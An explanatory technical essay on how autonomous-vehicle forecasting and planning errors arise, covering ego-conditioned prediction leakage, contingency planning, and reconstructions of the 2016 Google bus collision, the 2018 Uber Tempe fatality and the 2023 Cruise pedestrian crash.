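Among the drivers who went, 95 per cent found that the other driver yielded (570 of 600). A planner that goes without reading the cues those drivers read will meet a yielding driver only 70 per cent of the time. If the penalty is 100 points for a collision and 10 for waiting, a planner using the 95 per cent figure calculates an expected penalty of 5 for going, so the car goes. At the actual rate of 70 per cent, the expected penalty is 30, so it should have waited. With these penalties, going is worthwhile only if the other driver yields more than 90 per cent of the time, and the bias in the data raises the estimate from below that threshold to above it.

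*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) describes the error in statistical terms. An ego-conditioned model learns p(Y | X), the distribution of the other driver's behaviour Y in recordings where the ego car took path X. A planner needs p(Y | do(X)), the distribution of Y if the car takes path X regardless of what the other driver does. The two can differ even when the model receives every cue available at the start. A recorded driver who begins to pull out keeps watching the other car and gives up if it doesn't slow, so a completed manoeuvre is evidence that the other car slowed.

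Tang and colleagues compared a conditional forecast with what happened when a robot car carried out its plan. They simulated a robot car and a human-driven car, each 15 m from the point where their paths cross. The human approaches at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s, so the human would normally go first. The robot car then accelerates at 5 m/s² up to 10 m/s. In the simulation's driver model, the car due to arrive later normally gives way, so the conditional forecast treats the robot car's acceleration as evidence that the human has dropped back. It therefore predicts that the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot car carried out the plan in 10,000 simulated trials, the human sometimes failed to yield, and otherwise often braked much later than forecast. The simulated human drove very erratically, with random accelerations of typically 4 m/s², so we can infer little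 about real roads from the size of the difference between forecast and outcome.

Tang and colleagues also looked for the error in Trajectron++, a forecasting network, using nuScenes, a set of recorded urban drives. They split the ego vehicle's next six seconds of movement into three two-second parts and measured how much each part improved the forecasts of other road users over the first two seconds. The last two parts should contribute nothing, because nobody can react to a movement that hasn't happened yet. Instead, each contributed about a third as much as the first. The improvements were small, averaging about a centimetre, but most recorded traffic involves little negotiation, and the errors may be larger at merges and junctions.

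When they closed the channel through which the network received the later movements, the improper contribution fell to practically zero. The corrected network also scored worse on one standard measure, the likelihood it gave to the recorded paths. The original improved this by 13.4 per cent over a network without the ego plan, and the corrected one by only 4.8 per cent. A developer who picks the network with the best score would therefore pick the one with the leak. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) evaluates its forecasts in this way, feeding in the path the automated vehicle really took, and reports higher accuracy. Some of that gain may be legitimate, since drivers do react to each other, but the test can't separate that part from the leak. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable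 Autonomy* (2025), a survey, reports that standard benchmarks typically don't test ego-conditioned forecasts.

Planning can amplify the error, because the best-scoring plan is often one whose forecast is too optimistic, such as an aggressive move that rarely appears in the recordings. Tang and colleagues recommend a module that detects such unfamiliar plans. *INTERACT* (2026) obtains one forecast for each of several basic manoeuvres, then adjusts the chosen manoeuvre while penalizing large departures from the version used for the forecast. This keeps the predicted reaction relevant to the plan, but doesn't help if the prediction was too optimistic to begin with.

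### The bus on El Camino Real

On 14 February 2016, a Lexus test car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, pulled to the right side of a wide lane in Mountain View, California, to prepare for a right turn. It stopped because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. According to the company's accident report, quoted in *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016), the light turned green and a few cars passed. The Lexus then began to move back toward the centre of the lane as a public bus approached from behind.

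The car had detected the bus. Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016) explains that the software predicted the bus would yield because the car was ahead of it. The test driver, watching in the mirror, expected the same and didn't intervene. About three seconds later, the car, moving at under 2 mph (3 km/h), touched the side of the bus, which was travelling at about 15 mph (24 km/h). Nobody was hurt, but the collision damaged the car's left front fender and wheel and one sensor. The company accepted "some responsibility" because the collision wouldn't have happened if its car had stayed where it was.

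The software wrongly forecast how the bus driver would respond to the car's own move, so the planner was not overriding a correct forecast. Engineers can check for this kind of error by running the forecast twice, once with the car's actual plan and once with a plan to stay put. If the other vehicle slows only in the first forecast, the plan depended on it giving way. This test works only if the software uses the car's plan as an input to its forecasts, and the company did not specify in its account whether this software did. The company's explanation is equally consistent with a simple rule about which vehicle is in front.

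The company reviewed the collision and thousands of variations in simulation, then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. The correction is sensible but covers only one class of vehicle. The car could also have edged out and stopped again if the bus kept coming, since moderate braking at 2 mph would have stopped it within about 15 cm.

### Keeping a way out

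A conventional planner can overlook that option, because it chooses one trajectory for the whole horizon and scores it against all the forecasts together. Cui, Casas and colleagues (2021), in *LookOut*, built a planner that commits only to the first movement and keeps a separate continuation for each possible future. This is contingency planning. Their planner chooses the short first action a that minimizes

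maxᵢ c(a, Yᵢ) + Σᵢ pᵢ · min_b c(b, Yᵢ)

Each Yᵢ is one forecast of how everybody in the scene will move, pᵢ is its probability, c is the cost function and b is a continuation that starts where a ends. The first term takes the worst case among the forecasts, however improbable, so the opening movement has to be acceptable in all of them. The second term adds the cost of the best continuation for each forecast, weighted by that forecast's probability.

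This applies to the merge in the earlier example, where edging forward might carry a penalty of 1 point. Completing the merge would add no penalty if the other driver yields, but stopping again would add 12 points if the driver does not.

| Plan | Expected cost if yielding is 95% likely | Expected cost if yielding is 70% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Go regardless | 5 | 30 |
| Wait | 10 | 10 |
| Edge forward, then decide | 1.6 | 4.6 |

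Edging forward scores best in both columns, so the inflated estimate no longer leads to a dangerous choice. But the other driver's intention has to become clear while the ego vehicle can still stop, which may not happen on a short motorway ramp. The forecasts must also include a future in which the other driver keeps going, because the planner prepares continuations only for the futures it is given. Cui and colleagues trained their forecasting network to produce 15 varied futures, and rewarded it for futures that call for different responses from the car.

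LookOut tests its system in closed-loop simulation, where the planner's choices change what happens next and other vehicles react if the scene departs from the recording. The system collided in 7.93 per cent of runs, which lasted about 18 seconds and were based on difficult real situations. A conventional planner with the same forecasts collided in 12.80 per cent, so planning separate continuations cut collisions by 38 per cent. The best competing system, which used different forecasts and a conventional planner, collided in 8.54 per cent and covered less distance.

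Every collision rate in the published results is a multiple of 1/164, which suggests there were 164 simulations. If so, LookOut crashed 13 times, one fewer than the best competitor, and the conventional planner using LookOut's forecasts crashed 21 times. The comparison between LookOut and the conventional planner, which used identical forecasts, is better evidence, though the sample is still small.

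LookOut's forecasts don't depend on the ego vehicle's plan. If none of the 15 futures has a gap in the stream of traffic, the car plans to keep waiting in all of them, and it gets stuck like the robot in the cafeteria.

### Assertive merging in recent tests

Making fixed forecasts more accurate seems to offer limited gains. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) gave a planner called PDM-Closed perfect knowledge of other vehicles' recorded movements. On 1,118 scenarios from real driving, its score, which combines safety, progress and comfort, rose only from 92.84 with constant-velocity forecasts to 93.80 with perfect ones. On 80 harder scenarios, with jaywalkers and lane changes in dense traffic, the score rose from 42.52 to 46.96, which still left the planner far from competent. Removing forecasts altogether mattered much more, lowering the scores to 41.07 and 15.74.

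Tests with reactive traffic may make a planner that counts on others to yield look safer than it is. These benchmarks control the other vehicles with the intelligent driver model, a formula that slows a vehicle for whatever is ahead of it in its lane. Vehicles simulated this way give way to a car that has pushed in front of them more dependably than real drivers do.

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) tested the benefit and the danger of assertiveness. In slow merges into an adjacent lane, at about 12 km/h, the paper's own planner completed 75 per cent of its attempts. Three rival planners with ego-conditioned forecasts completed between 56 and 63 per cent, and a fourth rival completed 37.5 per cent. A planner that seldom merges avoids one kind of risk but can leave passengers stranded at the end of a lane.

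The second test was a merge from an on-ramp, where the approaching vehicle might yield or keep its speed. The same three ego-conditioned rival planners each collided in three to five of 20 runs. When the approaching vehicle didn't yield, the paper's planner detected this and waited for a safe gap. All of these planners used the same measure of collision risk, but the rivals calculated it from forecasts that overestimated the chance of the other driver yielding. A separate collision checker using those forecasts would have approved the same merges.

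## The 2018 Tempe crash: a collision recognised and the brakes held back

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system (ADS). An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The road was dry and lit, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 m) away.

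Google's test car in Mountain View moved into the path of a bus because its software had forecast that the bus would yield. Uber's software also made wrong forecasts at first, but 1.2 seconds before impact it forecast the collision and still did not brake. Uber gave investigators the software's internal record of the crash, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes that record and the rules that governed the brakes.

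### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Forecast and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path forecast; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary; not in the way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the left lane |
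| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the path; suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
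| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

Radar detected Herzberg first, and according to the log, every later label came from lidar. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her tracking history. With only one position to work from, it forecast that she would stay where she was. When a "vehicle" or "bicycle" label lasted long enough to build a history, the software assigned her the usual goal of continuing along the lane. It never forecast that she would walk across the road.

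The software could recognise pedestrians, but by default it did not predict that they would cross away from a crosswalk. It could still forecast such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured movement if it classified them as a pedestrian throughout, but it never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB noted that Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and that its operators regularly encountered people crossing mid-block, so the company should have anticipated the risk.

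A very simple forecast, that Herzberg would keep moving at the same speed, would have done better. When the radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the kerb of the central median. By 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left through lane, roughly another 10 feet on according to the published road widths, so her speed was about 1.8 m/s. At that speed, she would reach the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact, close to when the log first shows her partly in the car's path. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 74 m away, and braking at 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time.

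*Fast or Accurate?* (2022), an article on conflicting goals in automated vehicles, treats the crash as a failure to balance accuracy against speed, because the sensors gave conflicting information and the car did not resolve the conflict in time. The log only partly supports this. The labels were unstable, but the software also discarded a series of positions it had for the same moving object. If it had kept them, it would have made a better forecast without waiting for a certain label.

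The plan at 1.5 seconds relied on another wrong forecast. The software treated Herzberg as a stationary object and planned to pass to her right, but she was walking from left to right, into the car's intended path. Three tenths of a second later, it calculated that the car could no longer steer around her. It now wrongly labelled her a bicycle, but it placed her in the car's lane and correctly forecast a collision.

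When the radar detected her, the car was finishing its acceleration for the higher speed limit, and it gained another half a mile per hour over the next 1.4 seconds. At 3.6 seconds before impact, the software planned to slow for a right turn at the next intersection, so the car was slowing slightly as it approached her. It hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The data don't show whether the gradual slowdown planned at 0.2 seconds before impact had any effect before the operator took over.

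### What the software did in an emergency

Uber's software normally avoided other road users through gradual changes of speed and direction. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of deceleration, or if the deceleration would have to build up faster than 5 m/s³. The second figure is a limit on jerk, and it means that full permitted braking took 1.4 seconds to develop. In an emergency, the software followed a fixed procedure:

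1. It suppressed braking for one second while it verified the hazard and calculated another path. Uber called this "action suppression". The operator could take over during that second but received no alert.
2. If the hazard remained and the car could still avoid a collision within both limits, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If the car could not avoid a collision within the limits, the software sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown. It did not brake hard just to reduce the impact speed.

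At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and had about 22.3 m left. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 19.3² / (2 × 22.3), or about 8.4 m/s². Police tests found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9.0 m/s². It was therefore just physically able to stop in time, but only by braking harder than the limit Uber had set.

By definition, an emergency already required more braking than the software was permitted to use when the one-second suppression began. Driving toward a stationary obstacle for another second can only increase the braking needed, so the software could reach step 2 only if something had changed during that second, for example because the obstacle had moved or a new path had opened. If the hazard was real and stayed where it was, the software went to step 3 and slowed the car only gradually.

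The software also responded least when the danger was greatest. It could brake at once if avoiding a hazard required slightly less than the maximum permitted braking, but it did nothing for a second if slightly more was required. The last rule worked much like a fixed penalty for a collision, because it attached no value to reducing the speed of an unavoidable impact.

According to the NTSB, the software alerted the operator a fifth of a second before the impact, when it stopped suppressing braking. Accounts of the crash sometimes get this timing wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the software as alerting the operator while it was still suppressing braking.

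### Why Uber held back the brakes

Uber told investigators that it used action suppression because of false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for a hazard that didn't exist. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, explained in *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality* (2018) that a needless hard stop can injure passengers without seat belts or cause the driver behind to hit the car. He accepted that a prototype might leave hard braking to its operator, but found it very odd that the software gave no alert. He also pointed out that mild braking does little harm when the alarm is false, so it was an option between an emergency stop and no response.

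In the comments on *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, a later post by Templeton, one reader defended a shorter delay. The reader argued that an obstacle that appears suddenly may well be a plastic bag or a sensor error, and that another 0.1 to 0.3 seconds of data could be enough to tell. Templeton objected that Uber's system delayed emergency braking for every obstacle, real or false. The reader also thought a full second was far too long, and saw no reason for any delay when an unidentified object was already in the next lane.

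Uber relied on the operator to intervene when the car held back its brakes. She was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and a camera in the car shows her looking down from six seconds before the impact until about one second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, so there was no second person who might have noticed the pedestrian or the phone.

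Suppressing braking for a second added little to this protection. An attentive operator would probably have braked before the software recognised an emergency, and without an alert, an inattentive operator had no reason to look up.

The Volvo also came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands from the two systems. Uber's replacement was weaker in some respects, since it did not use the car's full braking force or brake to soften an impact.

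Uber may also have turned off emergency braking partly to impress its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride planned for about April 2018, according to employees and internal documents cited by Matousek and Bort in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*. This fits the explanation Uber gave investigators, since frequent false alarms would have spoiled such a ride. But the claim comes largely from unnamed employees, and the article doesn't make clear whether it concerns Volvo's system, Uber's own rules or both.

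### What braking at 1.2 seconds could have done

The impact speeds below are estimates calculated from the logged speeds, not findings of the investigation. Each assumes the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s), 22.3 m from the point of impact, and that Herzberg would have been at that same point when the car arrived.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated impact speed |
|---|---|
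| Actual crash | 39 mph (63 km/h) |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph (56 km/h) |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | 23 mph (37 km/h) |
| 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph (28 km/h) |
| 9.0 m/s² (0.92 g) at once | None; the car stops about 1.6 m short |

For constant braking, the impact speed is √(v² − 2ad), where v is the starting speed, a the deceleration and d the distance. Under a jerk limit j, the deceleration builds up from zero, so after t seconds the car has slowed by ½jt². With j at 5 m/s³, the car would have reached Herzberg after about 1.24 seconds. It would have slowed by only 3.8 m/s, and its deceleration would still have been below the permitted 7 m/s². If the braking had built on the slight slowing already under way, the impact speed would have been about 31 mph.

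The jerk limit would thus have removed most of the benefit of braking, even without action suppression or the rule against mitigation braking. An impact at 17 mph carries about a fifth of the energy of one at 39 mph, while an impact at 35 mph carries about four fifths.

Removing action suppression alone would not have produced hard braking either. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software would have calculated that it could not avoid the collision within its limits and gone straight to the alert and the gradual slowdown. The operator would have heard the alert a second earlier, at about the time she looked up, which might have given her time to brake or steer a little. Allowing the software to brake to reduce the severity of the crash would have made almost no difference if it could do so only after the suppression ended, when the car had less than 4 m to go.

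These estimates leave out the time the computer needs to issue a command and the brakes need to respond. At 19.3 m/s, a delay of less than a tenth of a second uses up the 1.6 m margin in the last row. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the impact speed would be about 14 mph with braking at 0.92 g and about 24 mph with braking at 7 m/s². But braking also gives the pedestrian more time to move. With immediate braking at 7 m/s², the car would have arrived about 0.45 seconds later, and Herzberg would have walked perhaps another 0.7 m.

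Two outside estimates made soon after the crash are broadly similar. Todd Humphreys, quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop*, thought the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph. Templeton calculated that with emergency braking, the car would have stopped just short of Herzberg or barely touched her. He assumed a speed of 38 mph, and a car needs less room to stop from 38 than from 43. He added in his later post that such a result assumes instant decisions and instant brakes.

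When the software chose to steer, 1.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 28 m from the point of impact and full braking could have stopped it in 21 m. But within Uber's own braking limits, a stop from that speed took about 40 m. For the permitted braking to be enough, the software would have had to recognise the danger about 2.2 seconds before impact, when it was still forecasting a bicycle in the next lane.

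### Uber's changes and the re-simulations

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then, its software kept an object's past positions when the object's label changed, and could forecast that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had gradually shortened the suppression period and then removed it. The software now braked to make unavoidable crashes less severe, and the jerk limit had risen to 20 m/s³. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on during automated driving, after Uber moved its radars to another frequency and the two companies agreed on when each system would take priority.

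Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from slow driving. Under the new limits, a car can stop in about 11 m from 25 mph, compared with about 32 m from 45 mph, so at the lower speed far fewer objects, real or false, come close enough to require hard braking.

At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and correctly forecast that she would cross. It would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Braking at about 2.5 m/s² from that point would have stopped the car in time, so the emergency rules would not have applied. Many parts of the software had changed, so the test can't show how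 much of the improvement came from keeping the tracking history.

Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system with 20 variations of Herzberg's path and walking speed. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact. It prevented the collision in 17 variations, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation may be somewhat optimistic. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, and it specified that its pedestrian braking worked at up to 43 mph and could reduce speed by up to 28 mph. The car was travelling slightly above 43 mph when braking began, so if those limits applied exactly, the worst cases would still end in an impact at about 15 mph. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also drove the same model at a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed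 significantly before hitting it.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) says that the company's simulations can predict what could have happened, but not exactly what would have happened. All such tests share this limit. Herzberg turned to look at the car about a second before the impact. If it had braked earlier, she might have stopped, hurried or turned back.

### Finding the cause

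Before the log became public, outsiders had to guess which part of the software had failed. Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona*, relayed a leak attributing the crash to the software that decides whether to avoid an object. The original report of the leak said that Uber had tuned its software to react less to harmless objects such as plastic bags. The log shows that, rather than dismissing Herzberg as harmless debris, the software tracked her for more than four seconds while forecasting that she would stay out of the car's path, then recognised a collision and withheld the brakes.

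According to the final report, the software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but only outside the suppression period and only if braking would prevent the crash. The preliminary findings had left a different false impression by stating that emergency braking was "not enabled" under computer control, as quoted in Engadget's *NTSB's preliminary report on Uber crash focuses on emergency braking* (2018).

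The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her. Its contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. Visual Expert objects that the list leaves out the driving system itself. Investigators separately found, though, that the ban on braking in unavoidable crashes had increased the risk of testing on public roads. They reasoned that a developmental system will make mistakes, so safety depends on the layers of protection around it. That explains their emphasis on Uber's management, but a reader of the probable cause alone would not learn that the software had recognised the collision.

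The evidence for that recognition is strong but comes largely from Uber. Investigators checked the car's movements against Volvo's own recorders, and the data agreed. Uber supplied the labels and forecasts, and the chief of staff of its self-driving unit belonged to the group that prepared the technical report. But Uber had little reason to invent a log so damaging to itself. The published table lists only changes in labels and forecasts, without scores for the trajectories the planner rejected, so it doesn't show why the software selected steering over braking at 1.5 seconds.

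One crash is also too little evidence to tell how often action suppression prevented a dangerous false stop or delayed a necessary one. Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents involving its cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Unexpected braking may have contributed to some of these, which would help explain Uber's caution, but the published figures don't include what the test cars were doing at the time.

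## The 2023 San Francisco crash: two forecast paths that met and were not treated as a hazard

In Tempe, Uber's software detected that its own car was about to hit a pedestrian and withheld braking. Almost five seconds before a Cruise robotaxi hit a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, its software forecast that her path would meet that of another car, in the next lane. Neither forecast path entered the robotaxi's own lane, and the robotaxi kept accelerating.

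The fullest account comes from a filing that Cruise (2024), then a General Motors subsidiary, made to the California Public Utilities Commission. It contains a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent and a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators. Koopman, of Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timings from both documents into a single timeline.

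### From the green light to the impact

At about 9:29 pm, the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars pulled away. A pedestrian then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal, and walked across the robotaxi's lane into the Nissan's.

| Seconds before impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event | Software's forecast or response |
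|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | 5.5 | She steps into the crosswalk | Forecasts 0.2 s later that she will cross the robotaxi's lane; car keeps accelerating |
| 5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | Car keeps accelerating |
| 4.8 | about 15 | She is in the Nissan's lane | Forecast paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| 4.7 | 15.0 | She stops, blocked by oncoming traffic | Car keeps accelerating |
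| 2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | No forecast that either will enter the robotaxi's path |
| 2.0 | about 17.6 | The Nissan is carrying her forward | Tracking becomes intermittent |
| 1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan | Car accelerates gently |
| 0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 ft (6.55 m) ahead | Car still speeds up slightly |
| 0.41 | about 19 | – | Collision checker predicts an imminent collision |
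| 0.25 | 19.1 | – | Software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her | – |

The robotaxi's first acceleration rested on a correct forecast, although it looks the worst. The car more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian was in its lane, because the software forecast that she would be clear before it arrived. Based on the logged speeds, the car was still about 40 m short of the eventual point of impact when she left its lane.

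The car then sped up by another 2.6 mph after she stopped in the Nissan's lane and before the Nissan hit her. By this time the software's forecasts included the collision. The software had tracked her for more than half a minute and had classified both her and the Nissan correctly, so this was not a missed detection.

Perception also failed after the impact, and the software repeatedly lost track of her as she tumbled over the Nissan. It finally braked in response to "occupied space" in front of the Cruise car, but had not reliably identified it as a person. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so the software apparently worked as Cruise had designed it.

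The software misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull the car over, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 m) underneath it. She survived with severe injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging.

### Why the software gave the first collision no weight

According to Exponent, the software checked whether the predicted path of the pedestrian or the Nissan was likely to conflict with the robotaxi's planned trajectory, but not whether the pedestrian and the Nissan might collide with each other. Investigators could see that conflict when they examined the recorded forecasts, but nothing in the published account suggests that the software ever compared the two.

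Cruise has not published its cost function, but the planner of Zeng and colleagues shows how such a gap can arise. It adds a fixed collision penalty, λ, only when a candidate trajectory collides with a forecast path. If the pedestrian's path and the Nissan's both stay out of the robotaxi's lane, the collision penalty is zero whether the robotaxi accelerates, holds its speed or brakes. Braking still adds discomfort and lost time, so accelerating has the lowest total. Raising λ or forecasting with more certainty that the Nissan will hit her would not change this, because the penalty would still be zero.

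Yet the two forecasts together gave reason to think that the Nissan or the pedestrian might enter the robotaxi's lane. A car and a pedestrian can't occupy the same space, so if their forecast paths put them in the same place at the same time, at least one forecast is wrong. The Nissan might brake, which would be harmless, but it might also swerve into the robotaxi's lane or hit the pedestrian and throw her into it. Koopman points out that she might also have run back across the robotaxi's path if she had seen the Nissan coming.

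A planner could take this into account by adding a penalty for the consequences of a conflict between other road users:

λ · P(conflict) · P(someone enters the lane and the car hits them | conflict, τ)

The second probability depends on the candidate τ, because a slower car has more time to stop. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the Nissan fails to stop and, if it does, a 20 per cent chance that someone ends up in front of the robotaxi if the robotaxi keeps accelerating. With a penalty of 100 points for a collision, the expected penalty is 6 points. If easing off adds a penalty of 1 point for lost time and removes most of the risk, while braking to a stop adds 10 points, the planner eases off but doesn't stop. These numbers are invented, but they show that the planner wouldn't need to brake hard for every conflict in the next lane.

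Forecasting the whole scene together might not solve the problem. Drivers nearly always brake for someone standing in front of them, so a network trained on ordinary traffic might predict that the Nissan would stop, which would remove the hazard from the forecast. The planner would need to consider the less likely outcome, in which the Nissan doesn't stop, and have some forecast of where the pedestrian might end up after being hit. Koopman (2024) concludes in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that Cruise's software apparently had no way to represent the result of such an impact.

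The robotaxi did begin to keep slightly further right in its lane 4.6 seconds before the impact. Koopman suggests that it may have done so because of the pedestrian in the next lane. If so, the software may have penalized passing close to her, and moving a little to the right would reduce that penalty without delaying the car.

### How much braking would have been enough

The estimates below apply the stopping formula, v²/2d, to the logged speeds and assume the pedestrian would have ended up in the same place. The last column allows for 0.2 seconds of travel at a steady speed before the brakes take effect.

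| Braking command sent when | Speed (mph) | Distance to point of impact | Deceleration needed, no delay | Deceleration needed, 0.2 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Nissan hits her (2.9 s) | 17.6 | about 23 m | 0.14 g | 0.15 g |
| She separates from the Nissan (1.17 s) | 17.9 | about 9.7 m | 0.34 g | 0.40 g |
| She lands in the lane (0.78 s) | 18.4 | 6.55 m | 0.53 g | 0.70 g |
| The collision checker responds (0.41 s) | about 19 | about 3.5 m | 1.0 g | 2.0 g |

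Tyres on dry asphalt can usually slow a car at about 0.8 to 0.9 g, so the car could physically have stopped if it had braked as soon as she landed. Exponent reached the same conclusion, calculating that a brake request at least 0.78 seconds before the impact would have avoided contact. Its calculation allowed for a delay in the brakes, but the length of that delay is not public. Exponent also says that braking to a stop from about this speed takes 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. That is an average of roughly 0.7 g, which fits the estimate with a 0.2-second delay.

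The request had to go out at the moment she landed, which left no time for the software to detect her and decide what to do. The collision checker actually took 0.37 seconds to predict the collision, and the software took another 0.16 seconds to send commands. By then the car was about 2 m away. If the software had taken only 0.2 seconds, and the brakes another 0.2, braking at 0.7 g would have cut the impact speed from 18.6 mph to about 11 mph (17 km/h) and the impact energy by roughly two-thirds.

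Cruise initially said that the car had "braked aggressively to minimize the impact", according to Axios' *Driverless cars may need to drive more like humans* (2023). The car did brake hard, but it had slowed by only half a mile per hour before it hit her.

The car had much more room to respond earlier. If it had stopped accelerating when the pedestrian paused and held 15 mph, it would have been about 10 m away when she landed, instead of 6.55 m. Even with the same half-second before the brake command, and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond, it could have stopped with a deceleration of about 0.45 g, close to the 0.44 g it averaged after the impact. The software therefore only had to treat the conflict in the next lane as a reason not to gain speed, without predicting where she would land or reacting any faster.

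Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. This is hard to reconcile with its own finding about a brake request more than two seconds after that impact. If the car had begun braking when the Nissan hit her, it would have needed about 0.15 g of deceleration to stop in time, gentler than much everyday braking.

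### The dispute over foresight

Cruise's staff thought the sequence was too unusual to plan for. After meeting California's vehicle regulator the next day, employees called the idea of predicting such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". In another internal statement, staff said nobody could reasonably have expected the Nissan to speed up, hit the pedestrian and send her over its roof into the robotaxi's lane.

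Koopman replies that a car hitting a pedestrian and throwing them into another lane is quite foreseeable. The software was also tracking a person who had stopped in a traffic lane and a car that was not slowing for her. Exponent partly agreed, even though Cruise had hired it. It listed the robotaxi's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Few people would have predicted this exact chain of events when the pedestrian stopped. But a planner can allow for the chance that someone stranded between lanes of moving traffic may not stay where she is, without predicting what will happen to her. Cruise's position would be stronger if slowing for such conflicts meant constant false alarms. City traffic is full of people and cars on converging paths, and most of them avoid each other. Koopman accepts that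 there is a trade-off between phantom braking and responding quickly to real obstacles. The public record doesn't include how often two forecasts met like this on Cruise's other drives, so we don't know how disruptive it would be to respond every time. In this case, though, holding speed might have been enough.

The comparison with human drivers is also less favourable to Cruise than it first appears. Exponent assumed that a driver takes 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, then 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. It concluded that a reasonable driver probably couldn't have avoided the pedestrian, even by responding when the Nissan hit them, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The two times add up to at least 3.1 seconds, which seems to support this conclusion.

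But a braking car covers the remaining distance more slowly, so it can stop short of a point it would have reached in 2.9 seconds at its original speed. On Exponent's figures, a driver who responded within about 2.3 seconds would have stopped in time. Only the faster part of Exponent's range falls within that limit. The same addition would also rule out stopping from 0.78 seconds before the impact, which Exponent found possible.

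Exponent acknowledged that some reasonable drivers would notice the Nissan's collision and brake or steer away. Others might miss it because of glare or a windscreen pillar blocking their view. The robotaxi's cameras recorded the impact, so its response is harder to excuse than that of a driver who never saw the collision.

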